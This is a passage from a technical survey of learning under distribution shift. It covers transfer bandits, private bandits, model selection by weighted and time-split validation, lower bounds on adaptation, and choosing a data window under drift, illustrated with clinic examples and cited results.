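| Mountain | 12,527 | 55.6 | 50.2 |
| East North Central | 20,686 | 56.8 | 51.9 |
| West South Central | 25,695 | 54.0 | 49.9 |
| Pacific | 34,870 | 51.6 | 48.7 |

Without old data, the method's regret was 72.0, worse than the 70.8 and 64.9 of two existing pricing methods. With all the data from another region, its regret fell by 28 to 32 percent, and the first quarter of the data produced at least three quarters of that reduction. The standard deviation across the 100 simulations was about 7 to 9 when the method used old data, so the differences between the four regions are small relative to the variation between runs.

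This is the most realistic of these tests, but part of it is a simulation. The lender's records show only whether a customer accepted the price offered. To compute regret, Wang and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the data from East South Central and treated its predictions as the true expected revenue. How well the results reflect performance with real borrowers therefore depends on that model's accuracy. Their guarantee also requires knowing γ and κ, and they leave estimating these to future work.

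### Keeping patients' data private

Old medical records are often sensitive. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Private Nonparametric Contextual Multi-armed Bandits with Transfer Learning*, consider a learner that never sees anyone's true data, because each person's device adds random noise before sending anything. The privacy level ε limits what a message can reveal: no message may be more than e^ε times as likely to come from one person as from another. A smaller ε means more privacy.

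For every bin and every treatment still on its list, the device sends two numbers. The first records whether the patient was in that bin and got that treatment, and the second records the outcome if so. The device must send these numbers for all bins, because leaving some out would reveal where the patient was. At ε = 1, the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of about 5.7, while the number without noise lies between 0 and 1, so only averages over very many patients are informative.

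With one old dataset, the same ε of at most 1 for everyone and a fixed number of treatments, the minimax regret per round is, up to logarithms,

(n_Q · ε² + (κ² · n_P · ε²)^((1+d)/(1+d+γ)))^(−(1+α)/(2+2d)).

Compared with Cai and colleagues' formula for β = 1, the outer exponent has 2 + 2d in place of 2 + d, so extra characteristics do more damage, and κ is squared. For α = γ = d = 1, ε = 1, 10,000 old patients and 100 new rounds:

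| Old data | Regret per round, no privacy | Regret per round, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0.10 |
| κ = 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| κ = 1 | 0.009 | 0.04 |

With privacy, records in which B is rare help very little. The 10,000 patients with κ = 0.1 help about as much as 22 new ones, compared with 178 without privacy. Results on B are equally rare in both cases, but with privacy the devices add as much noise for B as for A.

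Privacy also prevents some of the data reuse that the other algorithms depend on. When Ma and colleagues' algorithm splits a bin, it cannot determine which half an earlier patient belongs to, because that patient's message covered only the whole bin. Asking again would further reduce the patient's privacy, so the algorithm discards the new patients' earlier messages for that bin and starts collecting again in the two halves.

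Ma and colleagues' result allows several old datasets, each with its own γ, κ and ε, and the bound adds up their effective sample sizes. This avoids the weakness of averaging the exponents, as Suk and Kpotufe do for several changes. A dataset that doesn't overlap with the new population contributes nothing, but it doesn't reduce the value of the others. The learner has to know which dataset each record came from, whereas Suk and Kpotufe's learner sees one stream and doesn't know when it changed. Ma and colleagues' experiments on artificial and real data agree with the theory.

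## Choosing a model by validation on past data

Suk and Kpotufe's learner sets its bin width with a counting rule. Most systems have no such rule, so their developers choose tuning values, and often the type of model, by validation. They hold back part of the labeled data, train every candidate on the rest, and keep the candidate with the lowest error on the held-back part. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held back each time and averages the errors. If all the labeled data come from P, developers end up with the best candidate for P.

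### When the order of the models changes

Take patient types A and B again, with 90 percent type A under P and 90 percent type B under Q. Three models predict which patients will need hospital care, and each makes mistakes on both types:

| | Error on type A | Error on type B | Error under P | Error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 12% | 10.2% | 11.8% |
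| Model 3 | 8% | 35% | 10.7% | 32.3% |

Model 1 is best for the old patients and Model 2 for the new ones. Model 2 becomes better than Model 1 once type B makes up more than about 22 percent of patients. Model 3 is worse than Model 1 on both types, so it is worse for any mix of the two. The shift at least triples the error of both Model 1 and Model 3.

More held-out data from P make the clinic more likely to choose the wrong model. If the models' mistakes are independent within each type, Model 1 beats Model 2 about 75 percent of the time on 100 held-out old patients and 98 percent of the time on 1,000. The error estimates become more precise, but they are still estimates of error under P. Without information about Q, no method can tell the clinic whether the models' ranking has changed.

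Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained 48 neural networks with different settings on each of several biology tasks and calculated the rank correlation between the networks' errors on validation data and on test data. The correlation is 1 if both put the networks in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.44 and 0.77 in five tests on the properties of molecules, including tests on molecules with unfamiliar structures. It was 0.19 for predicting the effect of drugs absent from the training data, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two tasks on protein variants. These tests involve a change of domain, meaning a different kind of molecule or protein, not a shift over time.

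In the task with a correlation of −0.10, every new protein variant scored higher on the measured property than the best variant in the training data. The network that did best on the new variants had layers four times as wide as the one with the lowest validation error, and it used about twice the learning rate. Held-out data from the old range could not have shown that this network would do best on the new variants.

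### Weighting the held-out patients

In 2007 Sugiyama and colleagues proposed importance-weighted cross-validation, which corrects the validation error for covariate shift. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and its weaknesses. As in weighted training, the method multiplies the error on each held-out old patient by the density ratio, which turns an average over P into an average over Q. The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning right on average, for every candidate.

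Suppose the clinic holds out 900 patients of type A, each with a weight of 1/9, and 100 of type B, each with a weight of 9. Model 1 typically makes 45 mistakes on type A and 30 on type B, so its weighted error is (45/9 + 30 · 9)/1,000 = 27.5 percent. Model 2 typically makes 90 and 12, so its weighted error is (90/9 + 12 · 9)/1,000 = 11.8 percent. The clinic now picks Model 2 without needing outcomes from new patients.

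The estimate is noisy, however, because it depends mostly on the few held-out patients of type B. The table shows how often each kind of validation picks the model that is worse under Q, again with independent mistakes:

| Models compared | Held-out patients | Plain validation | Weighted validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 75% | 23% |
| 1 and 2 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 100 | 21% | 35% |
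| 1 and 3 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 20% |

Weighting helps a great deal in choosing between Models 1 and 2, because the shift reverses their order, but it does harm in choosing between Models 1 and 3, and the clinic doesn't know in advance which case it is in. Plain validation already ranks Models 1 and 3 correctly and can use all the held-out patients to confirm the ranking. Weighted validation relies almost entirely on type B, where there are few patients and the models differ little relative to the noise.

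You and colleagues give a bound on the variance. In one form, for errors between 0 and 1, the variance of a single weighted error is at most

w_max · R − R²,

where w_max is the largest density ratio and R is the model's error under Q. For Model 1 this is 9 · 0.275 − 0.275² ≈ 2.40, close to the true value of 2.36. Without weights the variance is 0.07. With 100 held-out patients, the clinic's weighted estimate of Model 1's 27.5 percent error therefore has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the ratio has no upper limit, this form of the bound is useless.

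You et al. reduce the variance in two ways. First, they calculate the density ratio from the features that a neural network has learned instead of from the raw inputs. Networks trained to work across domains learn features on which old and new data look more alike, so the ratios are smaller. Second, they adjust the error estimate using the fact that the weights average 1 under P. If the held-out sample happens to contain too many patients with large weights, the average weight will be above 1, and the method corrects for the excess. For Model 1 this adjustment would remove about 28 percent of the variance.

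In their experiments on a change of domain, models chosen this way performed nearly as well as models chosen with labels from the new domain. But the estimate from features is unbiased only if the same features lead to the same outcomes in both domains. For example, if a network reduced age to "over 60 or not", patients over 60 in the new domain might be older and sicker than those in the old domain, and no weight based on that feature could correct for the difference.

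Weighted validation has the same basic requirements as weighted training, including old data on every kind of patient found under Q. You and colleagues consider such coverage unlikely for raw images and text. If the relation between inputs and outcomes drifts, the clinic has to compare models on recent outcomes instead, for example in a rolling window.

### Splitting the data by time

Many companies validate on their newest data, which seems the natural choice under any kind of drift, but most academic benchmarks of tabular models don't. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found 53 that might contain drift over time, of which only 15 had the dates needed to split them by time. They assembled eight new datasets with dates, on subjects including house prices, loan defaults, restaurant cooking times and weather.

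To measure the effect of the split, they trained four types of model on three time-ordered splits of each dataset, where the test data come last, and on three random splits of the same size, where the test data are scattered among the training data. The models were a plain neural network, a neural network with a richer encoding of numbers, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and TabR, which looks up similar training records for each prediction.

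The models ranked differently on random and time-ordered splits. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on time-ordered splits in six of the eight datasets. On random splits, TabR beat the plain neural network on two datasets and XGBoost on the weather data. Results also varied more between training runs on time-ordered splits. A company that relied on random splits could therefore choose a type of model that performs worse on next month's data.

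The experiment measures shift over time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of validation, because the random splits change the training and test data too. In a random split, the training data usually includes records from just before and just after each test record, but a model predicting the future never has records from after the time it predicts.

### Training lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same eight datasets, always tested on the latest period, and changed only how they split the earlier data into training and validation sets. A random split beat a time-ordered one by 2.17 percent on average over 11 methods. This fits with the TabReD results. The test data should come after the training data, but the validation data need not.

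Suppose the clinic has ten months of records and wants to predict months 11 and 12. With a time-ordered division it trains on months 1 to 8 and validates on months 9 and 10. This causes two problems:

- The model never learns from months 9 and 10, the records most like the patients it will see. Cai and Ye call this the training lag.
- Validation takes place one to two months after the end of training, but the model will be in use three to four months after it. A candidate that ages badly can still look good. Cai and Ye call this validation bias.

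They measured each effect separately on three methods: a neural network, TabM, which averages several neural networks, and ModernNCA, which looks up similar records. To measure the effect of the lag, they trained on data closer to the test period and kept the validation and test data the same. Performance improved by 1.62 percent on average, and by 2.19 percent for ModernNCA, which depends most directly on having recent records to look up. To measure the effect of validation bias, they kept the training and test data the same and chose validation data whose distance in time from the training data was closer to that of the test data. This improved performance by 0.59 percent on average, and by 0.83 percent for TabM.

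Newer training data therefore helps more than choosing better among candidates. The clinic could get some of this gain by using months 9 and 10 to choose a model and then retraining it on all ten months. This is harder with neural networks, which usually need validation data to decide when to stop training.

Under Cai and Ye's own split, the clinic trains on months 3 to 10 and validates on months 1 and 2. The model then learns from the newest records, and the validation data are as far before the training period as the test data are after it. This assumes that the distribution moves about as much over two months in the past as over two months in the future. They compared the inputs on different dates and found trends, weekly or yearly cycles, and roughly equal differences between dates that were equally far apart. Validating on data from before the training period rather than after it lowered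 performance by 0.91 percent on average, less than the 1.62 percent gained by removing the lag. The drop varied a lot between datasets, partly because some have many more records in certain periods.

The table compares both divisions with the time-ordered one. A positive gain means better results, and a positive change in the standard deviation means less stable results.

| Method | Gain, random | Gain, Cai and Ye's | Standard deviation, random | Standard deviation, Cai and Ye's |
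|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 4.3% | 3.5% | +2% | +30% |
| ModernNCA | 2.5% | 2.5% | +75% | −11% |
| TabM | 1.5% | 1.3% | +44% | +38% |
| XGBoost | 1.8% | 2.1% | +456% | −15% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 1.7% | 2.1% | +616% | +9% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 2.2% | 2.2% | +154% | +17% |

Random division gives the same average gains as Cai and Ye's division, but much less stable results. Three of the 11 methods (XGBoost, LightGBM and TabR) account for more than three quarters of the average increase in instability. For the plain neural network, random division was better and more stable, so the advantage of Cai and Ye's division depends on the method.

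### A different choice and a worse choice

A mismatch between validation data and new data can change the clinic's choice without making it worse, because two candidates may do equally well on the new data. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, measured separately whether the choice changed and whether it got worse. They created the mismatch artificially, so it represents neither a shift over time nor a change of domain. They took 64 datasets of measurements over time and deleted between 5 and 30 percent of the values from the validation and test data. The missing values were either scattered points, as when a sensor occasionally skips a reading, or one continuous block, as when a sensor is off for an hour. They filled the gaps with straight lines and used the validation data to choose among three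 classifiers trained on complete data.

Validating with the wrong pattern of missing values changed the chosen classifier in 35.5 percent of comparisons. It lowered test accuracy by 1.14 percentage points on average (95 percent interval 0.79 to 1.51), and accuracy fell on 49 of the 64 datasets. In the comparisons where the choice changed, the average loss was about 3.2 points. Across all comparisons, the loss was negligible with 5 percent of the values missing and reached 2.46 points with 30 percent missing.

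The loss also depended on the direction of the mismatch. When the validation data had blocks and the test data had scattered gaps, the loss was 1.84 points. In the opposite case it was 0.44 points, with an interval that included zero. Both cases compare the same two validation results, so the number of changed choices is the same. Validation on blocks led researchers away from the classifier that was usually best on scattered gaps. When the test data had blocks, the choice of classifier mattered less.

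Counting only how often validation misses the best candidate can make the problem look worse than it is. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions in images from one source, then tested them on images from other institutions. In each of six searches over tuning values, they chose the value with the best validation score on the training source. In five of the six, another value did better on at least one test set.

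Being best on every test set is a demanding standard for a setting chosen by validation. In one search on polyp images, the learning rate chosen by validation scored 0.009 below the best rate on one outside test set, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap with the true outline. Repeating a training run with the same settings could change a score by as much as 0.013. Averaged over the three outside test sets, the chosen rate was the best of the four, scoring 0.757 compared with 0.744 for the next best. In a search on skin images, the chosen rate averaged 0.002 below the best. The study shows that the best setting differs between test sets, but not that choosing by validation measurably lowered scores.

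Validation can favor a larger change to a model than the new data require. Kutlusan and Li adapted a large pretrained network to breast images by adjusting a limited number of its parameters. Raising that number from 74,000 to 590,000 increased the validation score by 0.046 but changed the scores on images from other institutions by less than 0.005.

### Holding out whole domains

If the new data will come from a domain the model has never seen, it seems sensible to validate on unseen domains too. A developer with data from several hospitals could train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Pooled validation, a simpler alternative, holds out some patients from every hospital.

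In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) compared the two on image classification. He developed a rule on two image collections, then fixed it before testing it on two others, so that the test results could not influence its design. One test collection has animal photographs from four camera locations, and the other has images of the rear seats of ten car models. Each of the 14 locations and car models served once as the new domain.

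For each new domain, the rule started with 64 combinations of tuning values and kept the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy. It trained models with each of these, leaving out a different one of the remaining domains each time. It scored each combination by its average accuracy on the left-out domains minus the standard deviation across them, and chose the one with the highest score. This favors settings that work about equally well on every domain. Zaveri retrained the model with the chosen settings on all the available domains before testing it on the new one.

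The rule beat pooled validation by 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It always chose different settings from pooled validation, and these settings always scored better on the left-out domains, but they did better on five of the new domains and worse on nine. The rule gained 2.7 points on one camera location and lost 4.3 on one car model. The interval is too wide to show that the two methods are equally good, but there is no sign of a reliable gain to justify nearly three times as many training runs.

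In an earlier experiment, Zaveri scored settings by combining the average accuracy on left-out domains with the accuracy on the worst one. On product reviews, this lowered accuracy by 0.34 points compared with pooled validation, and it did worse in nine of ten repetitions. On images, the difference was −0.12 points, with an interval that included zero.

The differences were small partly because pooled validation already ranked the settings fairly well. On the two collections used for development, Zaveri measured the accuracy of all 64 combinations on the new domains. Its rank correlation with pooled validation accuracy was 0.81 for one collection and 0.94 for the other. The combination with the best pooled score was on average 0.9 points below the best one, while a typical combination was between 2.8 and 9.5 points below it. Random variation between training runs also makes small gains hard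 to detect. In the final test, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs with the same settings was typically 2.3 points on the animal photographs and 1.2 on the car seats.

Leaving out one domain tests how well the model handles differences between the known domains, but a new domain may differ in other ways. It also means each candidate is trained on fewer domains than the final model will be. Zaveri suggests both as possible explanations, but the experiments don't separate them.

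Validation becomes less useful as the shift gets more severe. Lawal and colleagues used only old data to tune 12 methods for predicting intervals on seven engineering datasets, then compared each tuned method with its default settings. When the new data overlapped with the old, methods that gained more in validation also tended to gain more on new data. Under a severe shift, the rank correlation between the two gains was only 0.04, so a large gain on old data did not make a gain on new data more likely. Most of these severe shifts were to inputs outside the range of the training data. One was a shift over time, in which the researchers calibrated an air quality sensor before December and then used it through the winter.

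### Signals from the trained network

When validation data are a poor guide, developers could instead look for signs in the network itself that it will work on new data. One candidate is the curvature of the training error, or how sharply the error rises when the weights change slightly. Many researchers expect networks with low curvature to generalize better. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested this measure and one that takes less computation, the average squared activity of the network's units on training examples.

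Neither activity nor curvature solved the problem. On the molecular tasks, where validation still worked, choosing the network with the lowest activity worked about as well as validation. On the protein task with a correlation of −0.10, the network chosen by validation scored 0.320 for how well its predictions ranked the new variants, compared with 0.303 for activity, 0.229 for curvature and 0.312 for a random choice. The best of the 48 networks had a squared error of 20.6 on the new variants, compared with 22.9 for the one chosen by validation. Combining activity with validation made the error significantly worse on this task, although it helped on one of the molecular tasks.

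Low activity did tend to go with a smaller generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on training data. But a network with a small gap isn't necessarily the best choice, because its error on new data can still be higher. For example, a network with 12 percent error on training data and a gap of 2 points has 14 percent error on new data, while one with 5 percent error on training data and a gap of 6 points has 11 percent.

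In the other protein task, such a measure typically selected a network that had learned almost nothing. Choosing by activity gave a lower squared error than choosing by validation in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical chosen network, 99.8 percent of the units were inactive, and it predicted nearly the same value for every variant. That value was close to the training average and happened to give a low squared error on the new variants, but a laboratory could not use it to decide which variants to make. Once Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded such networks, the advantage over validation was no longer significant. They recommend using these measures only as an additional check until one of them beats validation at choosing models.

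## What no method can achieve without knowing the shift

Suk and Kpotufe's bandit learner does almost as well as an oracle without knowing when the change happens or the values of γ, α and d. For several other properties of a problem, researchers have proved that every adaptive method that lacks this knowledge must fall short on at least some problems. A few dozen new outcomes are sometimes enough to close the gap, but in other cases no amount of new data is.

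### Patients unlike any in the old records

If some new patients fall in a region where P has no data, the transfer exponent γ is infinite. Old records can then lower the error only by a constant factor and cannot make it shrink faster as new records arrive.

The constant factor can still be valuable. Suppose new patients' ages are spread evenly between 20 and 100, and the clinic has unlimited old records but none from anyone over 84. A fifth of new patients are over 84. If every age is equally hard to predict, the old records remove the excess error for the other four fifths, so the total excess error is a fifth of what it would be with new records alone. With α = β = d = 1, a clinic without old records would need about 11 times as many new ones to reach the same error. But old records that include no one over 84 can't reduce the excess error by more than a factor of five, however many the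 clinic has.

Suppose the old records include no patients over 84. Two possible worlds could then differ only in the share of patients over 84 who need hospital care, 60 percent in one and 40 percent in the other. Both worlds would produce the same old records and the same ages among new patients, so a learner could not tell them apart from this data. Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bound applies even to a learner that knows both input distributions. That learner would know exactly what share of new patients are over 84, but not how many of them need hospital care.

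The clinic needs outcomes from the missing group, and even the first few help. In the example, the rate observed in 25 patients over 84 would fall on the same side of one half as the true rate about 85 percent of the time. The clinic would see that many in its first 125 or so new patients.

A straight line fitted to the old records would also give a prediction for these patients, but the old records cannot show whether the line still holds at their age. Kpotufe and Martinet extend their guarantee to cases where the old and new inputs do not overlap, but this adds a term for the mismatch, and no amount of old data removes that term.

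### Not knowing how smooth the relation is

When every label is observed, a classifier can be built without knowing the smoothness β by using Lepski's method. Suk and Kpotufe, however, assume β = 1 for their bandit learner.

This kind of assumption is hard to avoid for bandits. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, studied a learner that chooses from a continuous range of arms, such as every possible dose of a drug, and sees no inputs. They proved that without extra information, no strategy achieves the best possible regret for every degree of smoothness.

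The reason is that smooth and rough problems require different amounts of exploration. To have low regret on a smooth problem, a learner must rarely try doses that look poor. On a rough problem, a narrow range of good doses may lie among poor ones, and the learner can find it only by trying doses there. If the problem turns out to be smooth, those trials were wasted.

Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, worked out how large the loss is. Here β limits how quickly the expected outcome falls as the dose moves away from the best one, so it can be larger than 1. If the learner knows β, the best possible regret over T rounds is of order T^((β+1)/(2β+1)). If a strategy's regret on a smoother class of problems is at most B, its worst-case regret on a rougher class with exponent β is at least of order

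T · B^(−β/(β+1)).

A smaller B makes this bound larger, so doing better on smooth problems means doing worse on rough ones. Hadiji also gives an algorithm with a setting m between 1/2 and 1, whose regret is of order T to the power max(m, 1 − m · β/(β+1)). For each m, any algorithm that does better at one value of β must do worse at another. With a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is:

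| Smoothness β | β known | β unknown, m = 2/3 | β unknown, m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32,000 | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Gur, Momeni and Wager (2019) proved in *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* that the same problem affects contextual bandits. With one input, α = 1 and a million patients, again ignoring constants, a learner that knows β has a regret of about 100 if β = 1 and about 16 if β = 2. Any policy with the best rate for β = 2 must have a regret of at least about 250 on some problem with β = 1.

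In the proof, the expected outcomes of treatments A and B are two straight lines that cross, say at age 60, with B better for younger patients. A second problem is identical except that A's line has a small peak just below 60 that makes A better there. A policy that does very well on the straight lines hardly ever gives A to patients just below 60, so it has too few results to detect the peak.

Gur and colleagues rule out adaptation for some pairs of smoothness levels and leave open whether it is possible for others. Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, prove a similar result for bandits whose reward function belongs to a kernel family of unknown smoothness.

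Guessing β is risky, especially if the guess is too high. Gur and colleagues examined a standard policy that needs β as an input. If the guess is too low, the policy's worst-case regret grows as fast as it would on rougher problems. If the guess is too high, regret can grow in proportion to the number of patients.

Adding new patients doesn't solve the problem, because the learner's trials on them count toward its regret. In the example with 100 and 250, the gap widens as the number of patients grows. Separate trials whose losses don't count would solve it. Hadiji notes that if only the quality of the final recommendation matters, methods can adapt to unknown smoothness with guarantees that are worse by logarithmic factors. Knowing the best achievable outcome also helps. If the clinic knows that the best dose cures 80 percent of patients, it can stop searching when it finds a dose that does.

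### Relations that look alike at every scale

Cai and colleagues recover adaptation by assuming self-similarity. Smoothness sets an upper limit on bias: within a bin of width r, the expected outcome differs from the bin's average by at most a constant times r^β. Self-similarity adds a lower limit. At every width below some starting value, there must be a bin in which the largest difference is at least

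b · r^β

for some fixed b > 0. The bias then shrinks at the rate r^β, neither faster nor slower, and a learner can work out β from bins wide enough to hold many patients.

For example, suppose the expected outcome is the square root of x, so that β = 1/2. The average over the bin from 0 to r is two thirds of √r, and the value at x = 0 is zero, so the bias there is 0.33 for r = 1/4 and 0.17 for r = 1/16. Dividing the width by four halves the bias. If β were 1, the bias would fall to a quarter.

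The assumption rules out a relation that looks straight at every width the clinic can measure but has a narrow peak at a smaller scale. It also rules out a treatment that works equally well for everyone, since the bias is then zero at every width. For this reason, Cai and colleagues require only one treatment to be self-similar, for both the old and the new inputs.

Their algorithm averages outcomes in two sets of bins, one somewhat narrower than the other. It calculates β from the largest difference between the two sets of averages, which is close to the bias of the wider bins. It then subtracts a small correction, because overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If there are more old records than new rounds, the algorithm uses some of the old records to estimate β. Otherwise it uses the first new rounds, choosing treatments at random. In both cases, the share of the data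 it needs for the estimate shrinks toward zero as the data grow.

Cai and colleagues don't know whether the extra logarithmic factor in the algorithm's regret is avoidable. The algorithm needs upper and lower bounds on β and an upper bound on γ.

Cai and colleagues proved that self-similarity doesn't change the order of the minimax regret, so the assumption helps only in finding β. The clinic cannot fully check self-similarity from data, however, because the assumption covers bins too narrow to contain enough patients.

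### Choosing among model classes

Developers often choose between a simple type of model and a more flexible one. In *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) study this choice for classification, using a series of model classes, each containing the one before. They measure a class's complexity, c, by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For example, if each model in a class predicts hospital care for patients above some age cutoff, c is 1.

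They measure how well a class transfers by an exponent of their own, ρ. Take the model in the class that is best under P, and compare every other model in the class with it. The exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

(extra error under Q) ≤ C · (extra error under P)^(1/ρ).

With C = 1, a model that is one percentage point worse than the best on old patients is at most one point worse than the best on new patients if ρ = 1, but could be as much as 10 points worse if ρ = 2.

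The transfer exponent γ depends only on the two input distributions, but ρ also depends on the outcomes and the model class. In the earlier age example, where patients in the old data become scarce toward age 100, γ is 1. If nobody needs hospital care and the model class is age cutoffs, a model that predicts hospital care above age 92 is wrong about 1 percent of patients in the old data and 10 percent in the new data. Raising the cutoff to 99.2 lowers these errors to 0.01 percent and 1 percent. The error under Q is the square root of the error under P, so ρ is 2.

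With old data only, the excess error of a class is of order

(c/n_P)^(1/(2ρ)) + (excess error under Q of the class's best model for P).

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 old records and no new ones, and the second term is zero for two classes. The class with c = 100 and ρ = 2 gives an error of about (0.01)^(1/4) = 0.32. The smaller class, with c = 10 and ρ = 1, gives an error of about (0.001)^(1/2) = 0.03.

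An oracle that knows which class transfers better gets 0.03. The adaptive method of Hanneke and colleagues guarantees the error of the smallest class that contains the best model for the old patients. If that is the larger class here, the guarantee is 0.32. Old records can show which class fits old patients best, but ρ also depends on patients who are rare in those records. The same dilemma can arise even with simple neural networks, since Hanneke and colleagues construct cases in which wider networks have a larger ρ but a smaller second term.

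They prove that, in general, no adaptive method can improve on their guarantee. In the proof, two groups of patients are so rare under P that the old records most likely contain nobody from either. The models in the small class disagree with each other only about the first group, and the models that the larger class adds disagree only about the second. Under Q, one of the groups is much more common than the other. The right choice is the class whose models disagree only about the group that is rarer under Q, because mistakes about that group add little error under Q, but the old records contain no information about which group that is.

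Let ρ_a be the larger of the two exponents and ρ_b the smaller. Whatever method the clinic uses, there is a case where its excess error is at least n_P^(−1/ρ_a)/256 with probability at least 1/8. The oracle's rate is n_P^(−1/ρ_b). Since ρ_a can be arbitrarily large, the ratio of the method's error to the oracle's rate has no upper limit.

The theorem uses two classes of complexity 1 and outcomes without randomness, so the figures of 0.32 and 0.03 illustrate the formula for the error, not the theorem itself. The construction isn't pure covariate shift, because some patients outside the two rare groups have different outcomes under P and Q. A large enough sample of new inputs without outcomes would show which of the two groups is more common, but the theorem gives the learner only labeled data.

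A modest number of new labels can be enough to identify the better model. For n_P = 10,000 and ρ_a = 2, the proof works only if the clinic has at most 17 new labels. In the example with excess errors of 0.32 and 0.03, if the best possible predictor errs on 10 percent of new patients, the two models err on 42 and 13 percent. If their mistakes are independent, 30 new labels would identify the better model about 99 percent of the time.

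Smaller differences require more labels. In a second construction, Hanneke and colleagues show that with n_Q new labels, a loss of up to 1/(2n_Q) can be unavoidable with probability at least 1/4. With 50 labels, that is a loss of up to one percentage point. They leave open whether further assumptions about the model classes would narrow the gap.

### Deciding which old dataset to trust

A clinic may have several old datasets. If the outcomes for similar patients differ between them, it has to decide which ones to use.

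Suppose a clinic wants to estimate its patients' average on a blood test whose standard deviation between patients is 1. It has data from 100 new patients, and two hospitals have 10,000 records each. The hospitals' true averages differ by 0.2, and one of them equals the clinic's. If the clinic knew which hospital matched, it could pool that hospital's records with its own and get an expected squared error of about 0.0001.

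Using only its own patients, the clinic has an expected squared error of 0.01. If it instead uses the hospital whose average is closer to its own, it picks the wrong hospital about 16 percent of the time and is then off by 0.2. Its expected squared error is then about 0.0065, or 65 times the oracle's. More hospital records would only increase this ratio, because they make the hospitals' averages more precise but don't help the clinic tell which one applies.

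Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, calculated this cost for estimating k numbers, such as the averages of k blood tests. Suppose there are two or more old datasets with n records each, and their number is fixed. The worst-case ratio between the squared error of the best adaptive method and that of the oracle is of order

max{ n / (k · n_Q), 1 }.

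In the example, this factor is 100. With 20 blood tests instead of one, it falls to 5, because the oracle's error grows with the number of tests while the clinic still only has to find out which hospital it resembles. The disadvantage of not knowing the shift disappears once n_Q is about n/k, which is 10,000 new records for one test and 500 for 20 tests.

With only one old dataset, a method that doesn't know the shift can match one that does, up to a logarithmic factor. The clinic can pool the old and new data unless they clearly disagree, because pooling does little harm when the difference is too small to notice.

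The penalty for not knowing the shift grows with the number of datasets. Chakraborty and Maity show that with m datasets, each as large as the new one, the ratio is at least of order m/k. With 50 hospitals and five blood tests, that is at least about 10. Their upper and lower bounds don't always match in this harder case. For example, with 10 hospitals, 1,000 records from each and 20 tests, the number of new records needed to remove the penalty is between about 500 and 5,000, ignoring constants.

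Steve Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe had already proved a no-free-lunch result for classification in 2022. As Chakraborty and Maity describe it, adaptation becomes impossible if the number of datasets grows while each stays the same size. Hanneke and Kpotufe assume that the old and new datasets are equally large, and adaptation is then possible up to logarithmic factors if the number of datasets grows no faster than a power of log n. The penalty that Chakraborty and Maity find with only two old datasets arises when these are much larger than the new one.

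Extra structure can reduce how much a learner loses by not knowing the shift. For example, the datasets might fall into a few groups, with similar averages within each group, or the misleading datasets might differ so much from the new data that a simple test can detect them.

If the clinic knows the order of the datasets, from most to least similar to the new data, the penalty for not knowing the shift falls to a logarithmic factor. The clinic can then add one dataset at a time, starting with the most similar, and calculate a margin of error around each pooled estimate. It stops when no single value lies within all the margins so far. In a stream of data, the dates can supply this order if the distribution keeps moving in the same direction. Last month's records are then closer to today's than last year's are, and the clinic only has to decide how far back to go.

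## How far back to look when the relation itself drifts

Old records stay correct under covariate shift but slowly become wrong under concept drift. Suppose bacteria are becoming resistant to treatment A, and its cure rate falls by 0.05 percentage points with each new patient. The cure rate was then 20 points higher 400 patients ago than it is today. The usual remedy is a window, which means the clinic uses only the r most recent records. The methods below assume that the learner sees every outcome it needs, which is not true of a bandit whose rewards change.

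### The best window under steady drift

Averaging r outcomes leaves noise of at most about 1/√r. If the cure rate moves by at most Δ per patient, every record in the window is off by at most Δ · r. The error of the average is therefore at most

1/√r + Δ · r.

For Δ = 0.0005:

| Window r | Noise, 1/√r | Drift, Δ · r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
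| 400 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives r = (2Δ)^(−2/3), which is 100 here, and an error of 1.5 · (2Δ)^(1/3). The error is proportional to the cube root of the drift, so drift that is eight times slower halves the error and makes the best window four times as long. The bound is loose for a steady decline, because the average record in the window is half as old as the oldest. Halving the drift term to account for this gives a best window of about 160 and an error of 0.12.

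The formula doesn't include the total number of patients the clinic has seen. A million records would make the noise negligible if there were no drift, but with this drift they are no better than the last 100.

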